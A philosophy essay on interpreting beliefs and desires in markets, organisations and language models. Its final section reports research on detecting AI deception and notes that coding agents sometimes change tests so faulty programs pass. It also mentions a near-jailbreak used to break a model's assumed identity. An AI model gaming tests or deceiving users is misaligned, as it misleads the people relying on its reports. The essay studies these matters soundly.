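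Suppose a town has two residents, each with £100. One spends everything on tea and the other spends everything on coffee. Together they spend half their money on each, whatever the prices are, and a single consumer with £200 and the utility function

$$u = \sqrt{\text{tea} \times \text{coffee}}$$

would buy exactly the same. This consumer hates to be without either drink, since the utility is zero if one of them is missing. Neither resident is like that. A town of people who really did want both drinks equally would produce the same total, and so on average would a large town of Becker's dice-throwers.

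Alan Kirman made a broader case against the representative agent in his 1992 paper "Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?" One of his complaints is that a representative whose choices match the group's total now may still react differently from the group when something changes. If the tea drinker in the town gives the coffee drinker £40, prices and total income stay the same, so the imaginary consumer with £200 should buy what it bought before. But spending on tea falls from £100 to £60. The attributed preferences predicted well only while the distribution of income stayed the same.

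Kirman also points out that the representative may prefer one situation to another when every person it stands for has the opposite preference. A schematic example with two people, Ana and Ben, shows how this can happen. When prices change slightly, the representative is better off if people's gains in money add up to more than their losses. But an extra pound can matter more to a person at some prices than at others. Suppose that prices change twice:

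| | Ana | Ben | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change | Gains £5, each worth 2 to her: +10 | Loses £6, each worth 1 to him: −6 | Loses £1 |
| Second change | Loses £5, each worth 1 to her: −5 | Gains £4, each worth 2 to him: +8 | Gets worse again, by £1 |
| Overall | +5 | +2 | Worse off |

Both people end up better off, and the representative ends up worse off. So even if a set of preferences fits everything the market buys, it needn't summarise what people in the market want. An interpretivist who took the fit to show what the market wants would have to say that it wants something that would leave everyone in it worse off. It is more reasonable to regard the representative as a device for calculating totals. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer draw a related lesson from Becker. If random choosers produce the same demand curves as rational ones, successful predictions of demand give no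 reason to think that the market is doing what is best for people.

### Reading a price as a degree of belief

Some markets seem to have beliefs rather than desires. In a prediction market, a contract might pay a dollar if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 70 cents, people say that the market thinks the candidate has a 70 per cent chance. Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 that a single price for a good brings about the solution that "one single mind" might have reached with all the traders' information.

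The 70 per cent need not be close to what traders believe on average. In Manski (2005), *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Charles Manski works out what the price implies about their beliefs. He assumes that traders care only about their expected winnings, that no trader can move the price alone, and that how much money people have is unrelated to what they believe. The market offers a Yes contract at price π and a No contract at 1 − π. Anyone whose confidence *q* in the event is above π puts all their money on Yes, and anyone whose confidence is below π puts it all on No.

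There are as many Yes contracts as No contracts, and a pair of them costs a dollar, so the fraction of all the money that goes on Yes must be π. Since money and belief are unrelated, this is also the fraction of traders who favour Yes:

$$P(q > \pi) = \pi$$

At a price of 0.70, then, 70 per cent of traders are more than 0.70 confident and 30 per cent are less. That leaves a good deal open. The average is lowest if the 30 per cent are sure that the candidate will lose and the others are barely above 0.70, which gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. It is highest if the 30 per cent are just below 0.70 and the others are certain of victory, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.91. In general, the average belief *q̄* can be anywhere in the range

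$$\pi^2 < \bar{q} < 2\pi - \pi^2$$

The range is widest at a price of 0.50, where the average could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. At 0.95 it runs only from about 0.90 to just under 1.

So the market can "believe" that a candidate will probably win while its traders, on average, think that the candidate will narrowly lose. The traders' average can also change while the market's supposed belief stays the same. If a trader who was 0.9 confident sees the price of 0.70 and lowers their confidence to 0.8, they still want to buy Yes, so the price doesn't change.

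These extremes depend on Manski's assumptions, and he warns against applying the results directly to real markets. If traders dislike risk in a particular way (they maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth), the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) finds that the price is usually close to the average belief in a broad class of models. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replies instead that nobody had claimed the price was the average belief, only that it is a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best there is.

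That reply suits an interpretivist who wants to attribute a belief to the market itself, since a person's belief needn't be an average of anything either. The market's belief would also be highly coherent. If Yes and No together cost 95 cents, anyone could buy both and be sure of a dollar, so traders soon remove the discrepancy. And the price responds to evidence, for example by falling after the candidate does badly in a debate.

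But the price also responds to things that aren't evidence. Suppose traders' confidence that a candidate will win is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under Manski's assumptions the price is 0.50, because half of them are more confident than that. Now a group of the candidate's devotees arrives, all certain of victory and with as much money in total as everyone else has. The price has to satisfy π = ½ + ½(1 − π), so it jumps to 0.67. If the market is a thinker, it has changed its mind for no reason, whereas the traders' beliefs and budgets explain the jump. Describing the traders takes a little longer than describing the market as a thinker, but the description is still much shorter than the Martians' description of Mrs Gardner's caller, and it predicts better.

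### Aggregates and agents

On Philip Pettit's account of group minds, markets are mere aggregates. His 2003 essay "Groups with Minds of Their Own" reserves agency for what he calls social integrates, groups whose members reason as a group. These members treat the group's earlier judgements as binding and adjust later ones to fit, even where their own opinions differ. Traders instead act on their own opinions for their own profit, and no one in the market is responsible for keeping its positions coherent.

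This distinction seems right, but it concerns how a group becomes coherent, and so is in tension with List and Pettit's view that performance alone settles a system's attitudes. Arbitrage makes prices coherent very reliably, so markets perform very well on this point. *Explaining collective agency* defends an interpretivism on which interpreters must not treat a collective as a black box, and Pettit's reason for excluding markets seems to need a view of that sort.

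An interpretivist can exclude markets without looking inside, however, because a market hardly does anything. Strohmaier suggests that what a group's members do counts as the group's outward behaviour only when it engages with something outside the group. Buyers and sellers deal with one another, so by this criterion their trades are internal to the market, much as signals between neurons are internal to a brain. Outsiders see only a number, such as the prediction market's 0.70. The market has no desire that could combine with that number to make sense of an act, and it doesn't act on the number, for example by buying umbrellas when rain is likely.

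"The market thinks she will win" is better read as shorthand for the price together with the claim that such prices are reliable. Someone could instead grant the market a very thin attitude, as Dennett does for the thermostat. That would do little harm, since it wouldn't imply that the market could plan or be responsible for a crash. But it would be odd for an interpretivist, because the thermostat at least turns on the heat, and the market does nothing comparable.

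The verdict could change if someone connected the price to action. Suppose a company runs a prediction market among its staff on whether a product will be ready by June, and has a rule to postpone the advertising whenever the price falls below 0.50. The price now plays part of the role of a belief, because it responds to evidence and, given the company's aims, affects what the company does, but if anything has the belief, it is the company.

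## Organisations as believers

An organisation does far more than a market does. It hires, sues, borrows and apologises, and people explain all this by saying what it wants and believes. Tollefsen takes such talk literally and gives two examples. During a blockade, a navy sometimes fires on other ships. An observer who has read its published rules of engagement can explain this by saying that the navy fires, under conditions set out in the rules, on anyone it believes to have hostile intent. And when petrol prices rise, an observer can predict that Ford will discount its large vehicles, because Ford wants to avoid losing money on them and believes that fewer people will buy them. The argument from these examples is short:

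1. If an observer can reliably predict something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, then it has beliefs and desires.
2. Observers can reliably predict the behaviour of some groups in this way.
3. So some groups have beliefs and desires.

The main rival is Anthony Quinton's 1975 view that talk of groups having beliefs and desires is metaphorical. On this view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are.

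Tollefsen requires interpretable speech, and humanity as a whole fails this requirement. Strohmaier takes it to mean that a successful interpretation must include some predictions based on what the group says or about what it will say. Ford easily meets the requirement, since it publishes accounts, signs contracts and answers journalists. Meeting it doesn't mean that an interpreter should take a group at its word. If a carmaker's press office denies that the brakes are faulty while its lawyers set aside money for claims and its engineers redesign the brakes, the best interpretation is that the company believes the brakes are faulty and is lying.

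### The driver and the car

Sceptics about group belief can accept interpretivism and still resist the argument by asking whose behaviour the observer is predicting. Someone following a car can predict that it will stop at red lights, set off on green and slow down in traffic. Nobody infers that the car has beliefs, because its driver is responsible for what it does and the predictions are really about the driver. The sceptic says that senior officers are likewise responsible for what the navy does, and executives for what Ford charges, so the predictions are really about these people, who everyone already agrees have beliefs.

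This objection relies on the principle that if a distinct system *Y* is responsible for what *X* does, then someone who predicts *X* is really predicting *Y*. The principle is right about the car, the Martian marionette, and a company whose owner makes every decision. But Ford's executives are part of Ford, as Ana's brain is part of Ana. Her brain is responsible for her walk to the fridge, yet nobody concludes that the brain wants milk and Ana doesn't. Either a part counts as a distinct system, in which case the principle implies that Ana has no beliefs, or it doesn't, in which case the principle doesn't apply to Ford.

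The sceptic can answer that executives have beliefs of their own, whereas brain cells don't. This important difference means there is a rival explanation of what Ford does, in terms of the people who run it, but it doesn't show that Ford has no beliefs.

A group that holds a view none of its members holds would be harder to explain in this way. Suppose some members of a hiring committee rank the candidates B, A, C, the others rank them C, A, B, and they settle on A. One could say that the committee believes A should get the job, although no member believes this. But the sceptic can reply that the members have merely compromised. Rules of engagement might also require a ship to fire when no officer on board personally thinks it should. The officers still believe that they ought to follow the rules, and we can predict from this belief that they will fire.

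### What talk of Ford adds

The sceptic can also grant that observers apply the intentional stance to Ford itself, but object that they gain nothing by it, because predicting what a group will do already requires assumptions about its members. Once observers have made those assumptions, attributing beliefs to the group as well is as useless as attributing them to Dennett's lectern.

This seems wrong about Ford, because the observer can predict the discounts without knowing anything about the particular people in charge. The sceptic could say that the observer assumes only that whoever runs Ford wants it to make money. This is just as short, but it describes the executives only by their job and gives them the same aim that the observer attributed to Ford. Their private aims might mislead the observer, since one executive might want to retire early and another to protect the truck factory in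 her home town. Ford offers the discounts anyway, because it rewards people for serving its aims and replaces those who don't.

The prediction that a car will stop at a red light also holds when the driver changes, so this stability isn't enough to show that Ford has beliefs. But each new driver sees the light and decides to stop, whereas at Ford no one person needs to have all the relevant information. The sales staff may know that customers are staying away and the finance staff may know what unsold trucks cost, while a standing pricing rule combines the two.

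Nozick's Martians have no need to attribute beliefs to Ana, but an interpretivist may think that they would miss a real pattern. Such an interpretivist can't dismiss Ford's beliefs just because someone who knew everything about every employee would have no need to attribute them. For a group to have beliefs, though, the description of the group must capture a pattern that a comparably simple description of its members would miss, and sometimes it doesn't. Margaret Gilbert suggested that the beliefs of scientific communities explain which lines of research they pursue and who is likely to challenge them. Melinda Fagan replied that the attitudes of individual scientists explain these things equally well.

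Groups that do many different things have the best chance of passing the test. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, makes something similar part of the definition of a group agent, whose members must combine to pursue shared goals across varied scenarios.

### Three judges

Pettit's main argument for group minds is that an organised group can't simply adopt its members' views. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. They agree that the builder owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it.

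| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the builder break it? | Does the builder owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Judge Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. It arises in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of the judges' views on the two premises, so it would occur in about one case in eleven if those views were random.

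Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general version the discursive dilemma and argues that any group with purposes will face it. Such a group has to make its judgements consistent as a whole, and can't leave this to the members individually. List and Pettit proved that any voting rule that gives members equal weight, treats all propositions alike and allows every combination of consistent views will sometimes produce group judgements that are incomplete or inconsistent. The court might therefore derive its verdict from the majorities on the two premises. It would then order the builder to pay, although two of the three judges think the builder owes nothing.

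In an example from Franz Dietrich and List, which Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, discusses, the group adopts a view that every member rejects. Put in concrete terms, a company lets its engineers settle a technical question and its lawyers settle a legal one:

| | The batteries overheat | If they overheat, a recall is necessary | A recall is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Yes | No | No |
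| Lawyers | No | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Moen thinks such a group may look unintelligible from outside, because its well-informed members unanimously reject what it concludes. It seems more likely to look intelligible, because on each question the company believes the people who know most about it and then draws the obvious inference. An outsider who had heard what the engineers found and what the lawyers advised would predict the recall, but one who had only surveyed staff on whether a recall was necessary would expect none. The sceptic can still explain the recall by adding that the staff are committed to the procedure, as the naval officers are to their rules. But this explanation has to cite both departments' findings and the rule for combining them, so it is longer than the explanation in terms of what the company believes.

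### Members who vote against their own opinions

Moen objects, more persuasively, that members can misreport what they think. Suppose the court derives its verdict from the premises, and Judge Baker cares more about the verdict than about the reasons for it. Baker thinks the contract was valid but votes that it wasn't. This false vote creates a majority for the view that the contract was invalid, which reverses the verdict, so the builder owes nothing.

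Moen (2023) argues in *Groups as fictional agents* that virtually any procedure except a dictatorship is open to manipulation by voters or by whoever sets the agenda. In Moen's view, the judges' priorities matter more than the procedure. If Baker and Clark care most about the premises they accept, they will vote so that the builder owes damages, whether the court votes on the premises or directly on the verdict. If they care most about the verdict, the builder owes nothing either way. Moen concludes that individuals control the outcome, and that the group agent is at most a useful fiction.

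Moen adds that strategic voting stops a group's beliefs from following the evidence. A political party might have three members, all of whom believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose any policy to reduce emissions. They can't be sure how the others will vote on whether warming would justify such a policy, so to be safe they vote that greenhouse gases don't cause warming. The party now officially denies something that every member believes. An observer who expects it to believe what the evidence supports will be wrong, and will have to look at the members to find out why.

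List and Pettit recognise this problem and propose encouraging members to care about reasons as well as results, perhaps by making honest voting a source of esteem, though they admit that this is hard to achieve. Moen replies that a theory of real groups can't depend on idealised members.

But an observer can often make sense of a false group belief without knowing how anyone voted. The party in Moen's example has an obvious motive for denying that emissions cause warming, since it doesn't want to limit them. People also talk themselves out of inconvenient truths, and we still take them to have beliefs. Moen answers that a person who does this isn't made up of smaller agents who are lying to one another. That is true, but if attitudes are patterns in what a system does, then whether a group has them depends on how well the pattern holds, not on what disrupts it. How often strategic voting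 spoils predictions about groups is an empirical question, and a proof that members *could* manipulate a procedure doesn't answer it. The intentional stance probably works well for predicting Ford's prices but badly for predicting what a faction-ridden party will do.

### Believing and accepting

One might say that Moen's party doesn't believe its own statement and has only adopted it as a position. Some philosophers think this is true of every group view. They distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some purpose. A barrister may accept that a client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without believing it. Jonathan Cohen held that belief involves a disposition to feel that something is true, and groups presumably have no feelings. K. Brad Wray and Anthonie Meijers point out that groups adopt views to suit their goals, whereas belief should respond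 only to evidence. Raul Hakli adds that groups can change their views at will, which people can't do with their beliefs.

An interpretivist may reject the claims about the nature of belief on which these arguments rely. But the sceptic can also use the distinction between belief and acceptance against interpretivism. Ann's turning left towards the bank doesn't show whether she believes or merely accepts that the bank is on the left. Similarly, we can predict Ford's discounts equally well by saying that it merely accepts, rather than believes, that fewer people will buy large vehicles. If behaviour can't distinguish the two attitudes, predictive success shows only that Ford believes *or* accepts this.

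Tollefsen answers that accepting something involves believing it to some degree. This is hard to maintain, because people accept things purely for the sake of argument. A better answer is that a single act rarely shows whether someone believes a claim or only accepts it, but a wider range of acts often does. Outside court, the barrister wouldn't trust the client with the office keys. If Ford accepts that demand is falling only as an assumption for one sales campaign, its factories will keep building as many trucks as before. If it also cuts production, renegotiates with suppliers and reverses these changes when new sales figures contradict the claim, it is treating the claim as people treat their beliefs.

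This test also answers Hakli's point about control. If a board votes to announce that sales will rise, but the company's buyers keep ordering fewer parts, the vote has changed only what the company says. The test sorts group views into beliefs and acceptances much as it sorts people's, and many party resolutions will count only as acceptances.

### Which judgement is the court's?

Pettit's dilemma also produces a case of indeterminacy. With the same three sincere votes on each question, the court can reach opposite verdicts:

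| Procedure | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the verdict alone | Not settled | Not settled | No |

Neither set of judgements contains a contradiction, so rationality doesn't determine which set is the court's. The judges' opinions don't determine it either, since they are the same in both rows. If the court has an established procedure, that determines it, and the court's conduct will usually reveal which procedure it follows. The court orders the builder to pay or dismisses the claim, and it treats similar cases the same way afterwards.

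Moen would add that someone chose the procedure. If Baker presides and puts only the verdict to the vote, then Baker is the reason the builder owes nothing. Baker's choice explains how the court reached its judgement, but the judgement is still the court's, just as Ana's desire for a certain brand of coffee is her own even if an advertiser caused it.

Suppose instead that the judges have no procedure. They have written down their opinions, and what they do next depends on who speaks first. Then there seems to be no fact yet about whether the court thinks the builder owes damages, and few people would find this troubling.

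A smaller indeterminacy remains if the court votes only on the verdict. It holds that the builder owes nothing, so it is committed to thinking that there was no valid contract or that the builder didn't break it. On the usual treatment of ties, the court determinately believes that at least one of the premises is false, but it may be indeterminate which one it rejects. List and Pettit count this as a defect in the procedure, because an agent should have reasons for what it concludes. An interpretivist can be less troubled by it, since people also reject conclusions without having decided what is wrong with the argument.

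### Two committees with the same members

Strohmaier argues that there can be facts about a group's attitudes that its outward behaviour does not determine. In the example, a philosophy department fills each of its committees by drawing five names from an urn and then putting them back. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee get the same five members, so anything these people do to outsiders is an act of both committees. If they email the department about teaching methods, the signature may show which committee meant to send it. If they hide alarm clocks in the lecture rooms as a prank, there is no signature, but they would say which committee had planned it if threatened with dismissal. An interpretivist can appeal to this disposition.

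Strohmaier then describes a case without the disposition. University rules allow each committee to end its own existence, or the other's, just by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member declares that if a coin lands heads, each committee intends to end itself, and if tails, each intends to end the other. The coin lands heads, and both committees cease to exist. Nobody could have discovered their intentions before the coin landed, and the committees can't reveal them afterwards because they no longer exist. Yet the five members know what happened. Strohmaier concludes that only the proceedings inside the meeting settle which committee intended what.

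The two committees can't be the same, as an interpretivist could claim, because the teaching committee had duties that the other lacked. Denying that the committees had intentions is no better, since ordinary committees that discuss matters sensibly and publish their decisions are among the clearest candidates for group agents.

The committees' intentions were more plausibly indeterminate. Strohmaier objects that the members saw the coin land heads and would all describe the meeting in the same way. But the coin settled what the members declared, and this may not have given the two committees different intentions. Both committees would have ended whichever way the coin fell, and the intentions had no other effects. If attitudes are patterns in what a system does, there was hardly any pattern here.

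Interpretivists who think that heads did make a difference can give another answer. Suppose a man decides to order tea and dies of a stroke before he can speak. He would have asked for tea if he had lived, which seems a good reason to say that he intended to. Similarly, if a clerk had blocked the dissolution, the committees would have explained what each had meant to do. Strohmaier doesn't allow this, because he counts only dispositions that a group could actually display. Otherwise, he says, interpretivists would be inferring the dispositions from the group's inner workings. But what Ana would say about the milk also depends on the state of her brain, and interpretivists have always appealed to what people would say. So the example counts against the strict view that unrealisable dispositions don't matter, which interpretivists needn't hold.

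### Interpreters who look inside

Functionalists don't need such counterfactuals, because they can appeal directly to what happened in the meeting. Strohmaier cites Bryce Huebner's functionalism, which sets demanding conditions for beliefs and desires but allows that some groups meet them. To distinguish the two committees' intentions, Strohmaier suggests that an intention might have to be causally connected to the agent's representation of itself. The five members think of the teaching committee and the public engagement committee separately, so each intention can be connected to the right committee. Strohmaier admits that this condition would need independent support.

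Some interpretivists also consider a group's inner workings. In *Explaining collective agency*, Fabian Corver holds that the intentional states of the members involved in those workings should be the primary evidence about what the group believes and wants, whereas List and Pettit treat a system's make-up as indirect evidence at most. Corver's view would help with Moen's party, because an interpreter who knows that two members voted insincerely can conclude that the party is pretending.

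Brouwer and colleagues go further by giving Lewis's all-knowing interpreter, as Williams has developed the idea, an additional task when the subject is a group. Human beings all take in information in roughly the same way, but organisations differ enormously, so the interpreter has to work out what counts as a particular organisation's evidence and acts. Suppose Karl buys aeroplanes for an airline and has strong views about breakfast cereal. His views are not part of the airline's evidence, but those of the head of in-flight catering are. The interpreter considers different accounts of how information flows through the organisation and leads to action. All else being equal, the correct account is the one on which the organisation is most rational.

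This view goes beyond Corver's focus on members, since an organisation's beliefs needn't depend only on its members' minds. An electricity company may believe that a customer owes £40 because its automated billing system is in a certain state, even if no employee has looked at the account. When an outside lawyer acts for a company in a dispute that nobody in the company understands, the lawyer's choices count as the company's.

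Brouwer and colleagues don't discuss Strohmaier's committees, but their interpreter would know how the coin landed. Rationality alone wouldn't determine which intentions each committee has, since an interpretation that swapped them would make the committees no less rational. The interpreter would have to add that the simplest account of the committees takes their declarations at face value, as it did at every earlier meeting.

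Looking inside an organisation helps more with indeterminacy than with liberality. An interpreter who may choose any account of how information flows might find one that makes a market, or the whole of humanity, look fairly rational. So the requirement of predictive gain is still needed to exclude such cases.

Strohmaier thinks that an interpretivism that takes account of internal deliberation no longer differs in any interesting way from functionalism. Brouwer and colleagues might not mind, as they describe their theory as both functionalist and interpretationist. But the two approaches may still choose differently among a group's inner states. Suppose an electricity company's billing system records that a customer owes £40, while its complaints department has a file recording that they owe nothing. The billing system sends demands for payment, and the complaints department sends apologies.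 A functionalist who asks only whether each record plays the causal role of a belief may conclude that the company has two contradictory beliefs. Brouwer and colleagues' interpreter would first look for a reading that avoids the contradiction. Perhaps the complaints file records what the company has promised the customer, not what it thinks the customer owes. If no such reading fits what the company does, the interpreter will have to attribute the contradictory beliefs too. If functionalists include a tendency towards consistency in the causal role of belief, the two theories will agree about almost every organisation.

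## What a language model's behaviour settles about its beliefs and desires

A language model has no members whose beliefs could explain what it does, so a sceptic can't treat it as Quinton treats groups. It is a neural network, a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, adjusting the weights until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). To produce text, a program picks one of the tokens that the network rates as likely, adds it to the text so far and runs the network again.

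*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes how developers turn this predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT. They put the network inside a program that alternates between the user's text and the network's, and open each conversation with a preamble that sets the scene like a script. They also train the network further, using ratings that people or another model give its replies.

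### A new name for Robespierre

Some people think a language model is more like a library than a librarian. Lederman and Mahowald call a version of this view "bibliotechnism", which holds that models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" means something only because a person once wrote it. Lederman and Mahowald think even a model's new sentences could get their meaning second-hand, because the words come from human writing and the model arranges them intelligibly only because that writing was intelligible.

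Newly invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed when the Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, people introduce a name by intending it to refer to someone, so if GPT-4 had such an intention, the theory would explain how the name refers to Robespierre.

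If it didn't, somebody else's intentions have to do the work. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's replies during training. But a model without that training could probably do the task too.
- The model's makers. Someone who builds a thermometer can intend its readings to refer to temperatures that nobody has yet thought of. But one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model for conversation. It would be odd if only the second team's model could produce names that refer.
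- The user. But the same prompt could come by chance from a program that strings words together at random.
- The reader. But suppose a species of frog croaked only on nights before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from it, and yet the frog wouldn't be using a word.

This gives only limited support to the view that models have intentions, because it relies on the intuition that "Marion Starlight" refers to someone. Lederman and Mahowald themselves have some sympathy for denying this, while granting that most of what models write is meaningful.

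An interpretivist can also ask when GPT-4 settled on Robespierre. A person playing twenty questions who says "I've thought of something" has normally chosen an object, but *Role-Play with Large Language Models* points out that a model may not have. Generating the final answer several times from the same point in the game may produce different objects, each consistent with the model's earlier answers. One could test Marion Starlight in the same way, by copying the conversation a hundred times after the first few facts and asking in each copy who she is. If all hundred answers are "Robespierre", the choice was already settled. If sixty are "Robespierre" and forty are "Danton", the best interpretation is that the model had not yet chosen anyone.

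Interpretivists can often find out what a language model would do in other circumstances by rerunning it under those circumstances. They mostly have to guess what a person would do, because nobody can rerun a person in this way.

### Much more gain than a thermostat

Lederman and Mahowald judge an attribution of attitudes by whether it is accurate, makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and makes those predictions easy to derive. ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s, might fool someone for an hour, but describing it as a table of stock replies is more accurate than attributing attitudes to it, because the table also predicts its mistakes.

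Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and then asks for facts about Lu. The model might answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An observer could in principle calculate this answer from the weights, but it is far easier to predict it by supposing that the model believes what it was told about Lu and has ordinary beliefs about history professors. If the model also makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it is still useful, because it suggests that the model will place Lu's office in Cambridge.

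No rule as short as the thermostat's covers what a language model writes. The systems of 2026 also work as agents on software projects, reading files, running tests and changing their approach when something fails. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give an everyday example. A programmer sees that the model is getting confused because it thinks the project uses one tool for managing software packages when it uses another, and predicts that correcting this in the instructions will help. Attributing this belief takes a moment and often gives the right prediction.

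A sceptic might say that there is a short rule after all: the model writes what a person would write. This rule predicts that Lu holds office hours. But to apply it to the software project, an observer has to ask what a programmer would do if she wanted the program to work and thought the project used the wrong tool. The observer is therefore using the intentional stance to get predictions from the rule. The rule would show that the model's attitudes resemble people's, which is hardly a reason to deny that it has them.

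*AI Wellbeing* describes a small system that passes Bennett's unity test. In a simulated town called Smallville, a language model controls each resident, and a separate file stores the resident's observations, backstory and goals. One resident has the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. She meets the other residents, invites them and asks what they would like to do there, and plans for the party develop. Little besides the goal connects these conversations. The example is slightly too easy because the designers wrote the goal into the file, but an observer who had never seen the file would attribute the same goal to her.

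So the liberality objection has less force when applied to language models than to thermostats. An interpretivist who requires predictive gain can deny that thermostats have beliefs while accepting that language models do. Interpretivism doesn't require consciousness, though the models' apparent lack of it may be why some people still find it absurd to say they have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many theories rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs too. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly treats people's ordinary practice as support for ascribing beliefs and desires to models, but advises more caution about consciousness.

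### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to avoid arguing about whether language models have real beliefs. He says that a system *quasi-believes* that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that *p* under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, and he defines quasi-desire in the same way. Interpretivists give this definition for belief itself, but Chalmers uses it to define a new word and takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

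Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds talk of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires useful because it lets people describe models without committing themselves on whether the models have real ones. One can say that Anthropic's model Claude quasi-believes animal welfare is important, or that it quasi-desired to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists, as it did in one incident. Chalmers accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner can have quasi-beliefs. This is not a problem, because nobody has prior convictions about which things have quasi-beliefs.

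Goldstein and Lederman reject the retreat to quasi-beliefs. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs with tectonic plates. Plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology, and nobody calls them "as if" objects for that reason. Goldstein takes the same view of beliefs and desires that belong to the best theory of behaviour. If this is right, every quasi-belief that belongs to that theory is simply a belief.

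Chalmers's stipulation removes the liberality objection but not the indeterminacy objection. If two incompatible interpretations fit a model equally well, what it quasi-desires is as indeterminate as what it desires. Someone who wants to know what a model will do when its user's interests conflict with its maker's still has to choose between interpretations.

### One reply, three desires

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) observes that if people wrote what models write, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative replies. He asks which beliefs and desires, if any, motivate the models. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to suggest a birthday cake for Bea, who is allergic to nuts. It recommends a lemon cake and warns Ana that marzipan contains almonds. At least three interpretations fit this behaviour.

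| Interpretation | What the system wants | What it believes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | To continue the text as such texts usually go | That a lemon cake is the likeliest suggestion here |
| Helper | Bea to have a cake that is safe for her | That lemon cake is safe and marzipan isn't |
| Actor | To play a helpful assistant convincingly | That a helpful assistant would suggest lemon cake |

The predictor interpretation seems the best supported, since engineers trained the network to reduce its prediction errors. Smith and colleagues doubt that this shows what the model wants, because a process can select for one thing and produce something that pursues another. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but a fox chasing a rabbit wants the rabbit.

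Behaviour also counts against interpreting an assistant as wanting only to predict text. Suppose Ana pastes in half of an angry quarrel from an internet forum, without comment. A system that wanted to continue the text in the usual way would add another insult. An assistant is more likely to summarise the quarrel or ask what she wants done with it. Someone could reply that further training changed which texts the system is trying to match. But the only texts it now matches are its own replies, and one could attribute a desire to match its own output to any system, just as one could say that Ann wants only to make the turns she makes.

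### Telling a helper from an actor

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. To test a method for detecting it, researchers need examples they know are deceptive, so they must know what the model believes and wants. Many of the available examples put a model in a fictional role. In one, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention with a mask of professional calm, which suggests that it was writing a story.

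When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop roleplaying and asked it about itself, it almost always dropped the role and identified itself as Gemini. But when the opening instructions told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept that identity under ordinary questioning. It gave it up only when they presented convincing evidence or used something close to a trick for bypassing a model's training. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini that it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself.

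So there is an observable difference between playing a part and holding a belief, at least in clear cases. An actor stops when someone announces that the play is over. If we apply this to the assistant that advised Ana about the cake, the helper interpretation does rather well. When Gemini gave up being a secret agent, it went back to being Gemini the assistant, and no further announcement seems to reveal a performer behind the assistant. An "actor" who never leaves the role under any circumstances would make the same predictions as a helper, and an interpretivist should then say that the two descriptions don't differ. (People can get a model out of the assistant role by other means, which matters for the question of who has the attitudes.)

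Conversation alone is poor evidence of whether a system wants to help or merely wants to look helpful. As Smith and colleagues point out, the most convincing evidence that someone is lying is that they act against what they say. A model that only converses does almost nothing besides talk, so when it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement expresses its real belief.

Software agents provide more evidence. Suppose Ana asks one to make a program pass its tests. An agent that wants the program to work will repair the fault. One that wants only to look successful may change the tests so that the faulty program passes, especially if it expects nobody to check. Models sometimes do change the tests, but Smith and colleagues think much of this behaviour is probably a habit that training has rewarded, with no plan to mislead. They compare it with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs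 to go out and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs to go out, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it whines in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

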